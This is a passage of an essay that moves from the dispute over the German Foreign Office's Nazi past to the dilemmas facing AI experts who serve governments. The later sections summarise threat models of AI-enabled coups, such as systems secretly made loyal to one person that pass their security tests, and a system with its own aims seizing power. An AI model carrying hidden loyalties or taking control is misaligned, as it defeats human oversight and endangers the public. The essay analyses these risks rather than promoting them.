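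Koerfer also argued that if a UFO had carried off the entire Foreign Office in 1940 or 1941, the genocide would still have happened, but if it had taken Himmler, Heydrich and their headquarters, the murders would have been much harder to carry out. He is probably right, but this shows only that the ministry was not indispensable, and Koerfer himself said it would be foolish to deny its complicity. His interviewer replied that signing "no objections" was inexcusable even if an objection would have changed nothing, much as Weizsäcker's judges had reasoned.

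Hürter's most substantial objection was that the commission often wrote about "the" diplomats as a group, although its own evidence showed that party men who had joined in the later 1930s held most of the key posts in deportation policy. It also treated Trott, who joined in 1940, as not really belonging to the ministry, but counted newcomers who committed crimes as typical. The commission wrote that the ministry and the SS security headquarters had sometimes taken turns leading policy on the Jews, but it found that the ministry had little or no influence in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union, where most of the killing took place.

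Richard Evans, the Cambridge historian of Nazi Germany, likewise thought the report constantly tended to exaggerate the ministry's active part in Nazi crimes. Hans Mommsen complained that its focus on the Holocaust left out other Nazi violence. Hürter added that the commission had almost ignored ordinary foreign policy. Neither omission makes the diplomats look worse than they were. Hürter and Mayer expected including foreign policy to make the verdict harsher, since diplomats had also helped prepare the war.

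### A diplomat who did prevent something

Browning welcomed the book and said it confirmed his earlier findings. But he thought the commission should have distinguished more clearly between active helpers such as Rademacher and men such as Weizsäcker, who mainly failed to object. He also thought it had missed the most interesting case, Melchers.

When the SS asked the ministry about a measure against Jews, Melchers's desk replied on cases involving the Near East. He protected Palestinian Jews in German hands by warning of reprisals against German settlers in Palestine. Later the Germans told Turkey to take back some 2,400 Turkish Jews from occupied France or see them deported. Turkey at first showed no interest. Melchers argued that deporting them would help enemy propaganda and damage relations with a neutral country. He maintained this position for seven months despite pressure from the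 SS and his own ministry, until Turkey let at least some of them return.

Melchers also supported broadcasts and other propaganda that urged Arabs to kill Jews. Browning concluded that Melchers saved more Jews than he endangered only because the British army kept the Germans out of Palestine.

The man who helped to invent the story of a ministry full of secret opponents had therefore done some of what he claimed his colleagues had done. Frei and Hayes suggested that he had projected his own behaviour onto them. His success makes their defence harder to believe, because it shows that the head of one desk could hold up deportations for months with routine diplomatic arguments and keep his job. He could, however, point to a neutral government, which Weizsäcker could not do in the French case.

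### Disputes over authorship and motive

Other complaints concerned the book's authorship rather than the diplomats' conduct. Critics said that the four professors had spent a single day in the archive and were editors posing as authors. Hürter called this false labelling. Frei and Hayes replied that the book named the people who had drafted each chapter, and that the commission had repeatedly revised the drafts with them. Mentel notes that the papers the commission gave to the ministry's archive include no drafts, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

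Some attacks on the report were careless. Mommsen told an interviewer that the commission had not used the standard published edition of German diplomatic documents, but the report cites it dozens of times. Evans said the commission did not know two books that are in the report's bibliography.

Both sides also questioned each other's motives. Koerfer called the report a book of revenge, and others said it gave Fischer what he wanted. Zimmermann said some critics were offended because nobody had asked them to join the commission. Mentel finds that many of them could have expected an invitation in 2005, and that most of the expert critics had ties to the ministry, its archive or the Institute for Contemporary History. Koerfer was a grandson of Gerhart Feine and a godson of Weizsäcker's lawyer. Such connections are a reason to check a critic's claims, but Hürter's point about the newcomers rests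 on the commission's own evidence.

The critics had a better case against the publicity. The publisher's launch announcement, Haus der Kulturen der Welt's *The Foreign Office and the Past* (2010), stressed files "accessible in part for the first time". Rainer Blasius, a journalist and historian who led the newspaper campaign against the book, objected that scholars had refuted the legend long ago and that Rademacher's form had been known since his trial in 1952. Zimmermann answered that the public had forgotten it, and the reaction in 2010 supports him.

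### "A criminal organisation"

Conze, the commission's spokesman, caused the greatest uproar when he told Der Spiegel that the ministry had contributed as an institution to Nazi crimes, including the murder of the Jews. "In this sense", he added, one could call it a criminal organisation (translated by the World Socialist Web Site, 2010).

The phrase "criminal organisation" had a legal meaning at Nuremberg. The International Military Tribunal declared the SS, the Gestapo and the Nazi Party's leadership corps criminal organisations, which meant that courts could punish people for belonging to them. It declined to do the same for the government or the armed forces, and nobody proposed it for the Foreign Office. Conze seemed to be adding the Foreign Office to the list 64 years later.

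His colleagues disagreed about the phrase. Zeitgeschichte-online lists a radio interview from 25 October 2010 in which Zimmermann also used it. Frei told *Die Zeit*, a weekly newspaper, that the term did not appear in their book and was not helpful for analysis, though the ministry shared responsibility for the regime's crimes. Frei was right, because using the label means judging people by where they worked, and Haeften and Kolbe worked at the ministry too.

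### What survived

In June 2013 the main opponents met at a conference in Tutzing, near Munich. Michael Mayer, one of its organisers, concluded that the Foreign Office had no major part in the decision to murder the Jews, that its initiatives did not decisively drive the murders forward, and that it was not an equal partner of the SS security headquarters. According to Mentel, nobody contradicted these conclusions. Mayer added that the Foreign Office's basic participation in the Holocaust was beyond dispute. He and Hürter had both criticised the report, and they admit that they were not neutral. But according to Brechtken, Zimmermann announced at the conference that a Hebrew edition would correct the German edition's many errors.

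The findings most relevant to the diplomats' defence therefore survived the criticism. The diplomats had helped with the deportations, few had resisted, and many had returned to office and misrepresented what they had done. The critics paid much less attention to the chapters on the years after 1945, which Hürter and Mayer said in 2014 had yet to be thoroughly assessed by experts.

### An institution and its own history

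The returning diplomats controlled appointments as well as the ministry's account of its past. Kolbe, who could have contradicted them, never got back into the ministry. Melchers blocked the return of another opponent of the regime, Wolfgang zu Putlitz, who had defected to Britain in 1939, by citing what a dead superior had supposedly said about him. For almost fifty years the ministry refused to honour Scheliha because it believed the Gestapo's finding that he had been a paid Soviet agent. In Nüßlein's case, it relied on his own file.

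Until 1969, a legal office in the ministry also compiled lists of Germans wanted by foreign courts so that the Red Cross could warn them where they risked arrest. The office helped Klaus Barbie, the former Gestapo chief in Lyon, among others.

Bringing in outsiders ended the ministry's control over the story but did not produce an agreed history. Guido Westerwelle, the foreign minister who received the report, made it compulsory reading for trainee diplomats and later distanced himself from it. He again allowed fuller obituaries of diplomats with a Nazi past, case by case. The ministry refused a gift of 1,000 copies of a polemic by Koerfer against the commission, but bought a more balanced critique by a retired diplomat, Wolfgang Schultheiß, and sent it to every office that had received the report. From 2014, Conze and Schultheiß jointly discussed the report with each new class of trainees.

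## What the cases imply for experts asked to serve a government that seeks power through AI

The Nazi regime needed skilled officials to murder the Jews, even if, as Daniel Koerfer argued, it could have done so without its Foreign Office. The judges in the Ministries Case wrote in the *Judgment* that the Nazi programmes "were not self-executing" and owed much of their success to the "devotion and skill" of men in authority. They also adopted the International Military Tribunal's finding that Hitler "could not make aggressive war by himself" and needed statesmen, military leaders, diplomats and businessmen to cooperate.

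The judges were explaining why such men shared the guilt. But people a ruler needs can also stop him, as Berlin's civil servants helped to do during the Kapp Putsch of 1920.

### How AI could replace cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could free a ruler from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research nonprofit Forethought. They argue that AI systems more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

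1. A head of state or a commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone, so he no longer has to win human supporters.
2. The head of an AI project secretly makes its systems loyal to himself. The systems pass their security tests, the armed forces install them, and they later act on his behalf.
3. A few people get sole use of AI that far surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and build up their power until they can take control.

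Replacing officials with obedient machines would also remove the people who softened persecution from below. Detectives in Utrecht let Jews go, Wilhelm Melchers delayed a deportation for seven months, and Dr P. removed patients from the transport lists. Software that matched names, issued orders and checked the results would leave less room for such discretion, and it would keep running even if a thousand clerks resigned. The engineers who train and maintain the software would be harder to replace, so their refusal might have more effect than a clerk's did.

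No government can yet run an army or a police force this way. Some readers of the report also replied that such a coup would be dangerous for the plotter, who would have to trust his AI systems to seize power for him. Without human staff he could hardly control them, so a system with its own aims might take power instead. He would therefore have good reason to want safety researchers on his side. A method that makes AI reliably follow instructions lowers the risk that people lose control of it, but also makes it more useful to whoever gives the instructions.

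### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the US Defense Department gives some idea of what one AI builder's refusal can achieve. The situation was very different from Germany after 1933, because the department answered to an elected president and to the courts.

Anthropic was already supplying Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In January, after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked the software contractor Palantir whether those forces had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. He recalled fearing that "some refusal" by the software in the next operation could put troops at risk, according to Fortune (2026).

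Anthropic offered exceptions for particular uses. SecurityWeek reported that Michael rejected this because he could not predict everything the department might use AI for over the next 20 years. The department insisted on "all lawful use" instead. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), he threatened to end Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry.

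Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Department of War use the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so he would not allow mass domestic surveillance even where it was legal. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to control them. He said the department had turned down his offer of joint research on reliability. He wanted to keep serving the department and promised to help it move to another supplier if it dropped Anthropic.

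Michael argued mainly on democratic grounds that no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said that the military needed strong AI because potential adversaries were adopting it, and that OpenAI wanted to ease tensions between the department and the AI companies. It asked the department to offer every company the same terms, and opposed labelling Anthropic a risk. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it can enforce its own limits because the models run only in the cloud, it controls the safety software around them, and its security-cleared staff are involved. On 2 March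 it added a ban on deliberately using the system to surveil Americans, including through purchased data.

Critics doubted these limits. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objected that American governments had stretched "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programmes. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered the public no proof. The clause on autonomous weapons also applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI answers that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they later change.

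Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She supported AI's use in national security, but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She gave her reasons publicly when she resigned, whereas General Ludwig Beck agreed to keep his resignation secret until the 1938 crisis was over.

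The government carried out its threat against Anthropic. It designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. In August Judge Rita Lin found this to be unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

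On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling exposed businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in November.

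The department had other suppliers to turn to when Anthropic refused. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the department's terms, though some of them still had to prepare their systems for classified work. The quarrel may have helped OpenAI obtain its surveillance clause four days after Amodei's statement, but outsiders cannot tell. A developer's refusal evidently matters most while competitors are still catching up. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, partly so that no single company can secretly control them. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to do without one that refuses.

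In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from some cloud and AI services, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Microsoft said it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By then, according to the Guardian, the military had moved the recordings elsewhere.

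### Building, testing, operating and advising

How much an expert's refusal matters depends on the job. The table compares the four main roles.

| Role | What the expert adds beyond a replacement | Can anyone undo it? | Does it outlast the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a system | A great deal, if few people have the skill | Only while the builder controls access | Yes, once the government has its own copy |
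| Testing it | Repairs, and a trusted name | The tester can withdraw approval, but not the repairs | Yes |
| Operating it | Little in routine work; mercy or care in single cases | Sometimes, though rarely for the person harmed | Mostly not |
| Advising on its use | Access to the ruler, and workable rules | A later government can repeal the rules | Often |

Jacob Lentz's register of Dutch Jews would have served the Germans just as well if he had resigned the day he finished it. A developer who hands over a trained AI model is in the same position, because the government can copy it, retrain it to remove the safeguards, and keep using it. OpenAI's cloud arrangement avoids this problem because the company can cut off access if the department breaks the contract.

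A commander may see this power to withdraw as a danger. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The worry is reasonable, but it applies to almost any limit that a supplier can enforce. If a government accepts only limits it can remove, it is asking experts to trust its future leaders as well as its present ones.

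Work that outlasts an official's time in office can also do good. The narrow definition of a Jew that Bernhard Lösener fought for was still protecting people two years after he left his post. A builder or adviser therefore has to ask whether a successor could easily turn the work to a worse purpose. A population register is much easier to misuse than a log of every search, which officials cannot alter and a court can read.

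Operators can wait and see with the least risk, because their contribution largely stops when they leave. They may also be the first to notice abuse, but they are the easiest to replace with other people, and perhaps soon with software.

### A safety evaluator and a monitoring system

Suppose an interior ministry asks an outside evaluator to test a system that combines citizens' travel records, purchases and messages, and flags people for the police to investigate. The ministry says it is looking for terrorists, but the evaluator thinks it might also use the system against its critics.

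The ministry wants the expert to find out how often the system flags the wrong person. If the ministry is telling the truth about its aims, her work will spare innocent people from arrest. If it is hunting critics, her work will still spare some bystanders, but it will also help the police find the critics, and her reputation may reassure parliament and the courts.

The comparison G > C + O applies to her as well: the harm she prevents must exceed the harm she adds plus the good she could do outside. Let *p* be the chance that the ministry misuses the system. Using invented numbers, suppose she prevents 40 units of harm if the ministry is honest and 10 if it is not, and adds 60 units only if it is not. Outside, she could do 10 units of good by publishing a critique or advising parliament. Then:

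G = 40(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 40 − 30*p*

C = 60*p*

O = 10

She should accept if 40 − 30*p* > 60*p* + 10, which means that *p* must be below one third.

| Invented case | G | C | O | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent chance of misuse | 34 | 12 | 10 | Accept |
| 30 per cent | 31 | 18 | 10 | Accept |
| 40 per cent | 28 | 24 | 10 | Decline |
| 40 per cent, but a right to publish her findings halves C | 28 | 12 | 10 | Accept |
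| 30 per cent, and an even chance that an equally good and respected evaluator would do the work instead | 15.5 | 9 | 10 | Decline |

In the last case, half of the good and half of the harm would happen without her, but she would still give up everything she could do outside government. An expert who is easy to replace with someone equally careful therefore has less reason to take the job, even though she would add less harm by taking it.

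*p* is the hardest number to estimate, and the ministry controls most of the evidence. She can learn something by asking for conditions that an honest ministry could easily accept, such as a permanent log of searches, a judge's approval for each investigation, and the right to publish her results. A refusal would not prove bad intentions, because security services often have real secrets to protect. But if the ministry refused to let even a judge with security clearance see the log, she should raise her estimate.

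She also has to decide in advance what she would do if she found the police were searching for critics. The Ministries judges held that a person with a duty to speak the truth who conceals a crime, or suppresses evidence of it, is an accessory. They applied this to international crimes, and most surveillance is not an international crime. But an evaluator who reports an excellent error rate and leaves out the searches for critics is doing something morally similar.

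### Setting terms before starting

Luban points out that someone offered a government job faces much the same dilemma as an official deciding whether to stay. Most AI experts are in the first position, so they can set terms before they start, an advantage the German officials of 1933 lacked because they already had their posts.

If the evaluator writes down in advance what would make her leave, her conditions should be events that another person could recognise, for example:

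- The ministry adds political opinion or religion to the search terms.
- It stops her from seeing the log of searches.
- It quotes her report but leaves out the limits she stated.
- A court or parliament loses the power to review the system.
- Six months pass and the ministry has made none of the changes she called essential.

She should also keep a record as she works, including her defeats, as Helmuth James von Moltke did in his letters. A useful record would contain the system's settings before and after each change she asked for, and the requests the ministry refused. Secrecy laws may forbid her to take such papers home, so she should agree beforehand on an inspector or a parliamentary committee that can hold them.

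Luban's condition that an official needs allies also applies to an expert asked to serve such a government. He adds that objecting aloud makes a person rehearse her reasons and makes backing down later embarrassing. Allies in other organisations would help too. Max Planck thought a joint protest by German professors was hopeless, but only a handful of companies and evaluators can do the most advanced AI work, so they could agree on minimum terms far more easily than the professors could. In February 2026 the leading companies had no such agreement, and the Pentagon dealt with each of them separately.

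A narrow task makes it harder for the ministry to extend her work in small steps, the way the Germans extended their demands on Dutch officials. She could agree to test only the log and the limits on searches, and decline to make the system more accurate at finding people. OpenAI's contract has a restriction of this kind. The department needs a new agreement before intelligence agencies such as the NSA can use OpenAI's services.

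### The case for taking part

The experts who worry most about mistakes and abuse are the most likely to refuse such work, and if they all do, the government will buy its systems from people who worry less. The decrees against the Jews had no decent purpose that better drafting could have served, but a military or police system may well have one. If that system is badly tested, it can kill bystanders or send the wrong person to prison. Amodei and OpenAI both argued that democracies need strong AI to defend themselves, and OpenAI assigned its own safety researchers to the contract. If careful experts withdraw only from democracies, where they are free to do so, dictatorships may gain an advantage.

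Early on, nobody can be sure what a government intends. To convict a man for his part in an aggressive war, the Ministries judges required that he knew the war was aggressive. Suspicion was not enough, and they did not expect him to investigate his country's cause himself. They thought any stricter test would be "both impracticable and unjust". An expert who treated every surveillance contract as the start of a dictatorship would usually be wrong, and would deny ordinary governments help with ordinary crime.

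Experts who refuse to serve are also using power. If a few engineers can decide what an elected government may do, they have some of the unaccountable control that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. This objection to refusing is strong against a supplier that secretly disables a system after selling it, but much weaker against one that states its limits openly and lets the government buy elsewhere, as Amodei offered to do.

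Comparisons with Nazi Germany can mislead. People study its officials because they know the regime committed genocide, but most governments that buy surveillance tools do not go on to do so. Someone watching for a repeat of 1933 may also overlook abuses that develop differently, or excuse them because they are milder.

These are good reasons to take some of the work, but they do not justify every role equally. The claim that a less careful expert would step in is the same argument the officials made about their replacements, and it needs the same evidence. The Ministries judges were also setting a standard for criminal punishment. A person deciding whether to accept a contract can reasonably act on a one in three chance of serious abuse, even though that probability would never be enough to convict anyone.

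Courts and a free press can correct some abuses in the United States in 2026, as they could not in Germany after 1933. That makes it safer for an expert to help the government, but it also means the expert can do more good outside it. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government, and won one ruling and lost another. It says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars, but it remained in business. An expert who can publish, sue or advise a legislature has a much weaker excuse for staying and saying nothing than an official in Nazi Berlin had.

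A refusal can achieve most before a system exists, but that is also when an expert knows least about the government's intentions. While those intentions remain unclear, an expert can reasonably accept work that they can later withdraw. They should be much slower to hand over a system that the government can copy, alter and run without their help.
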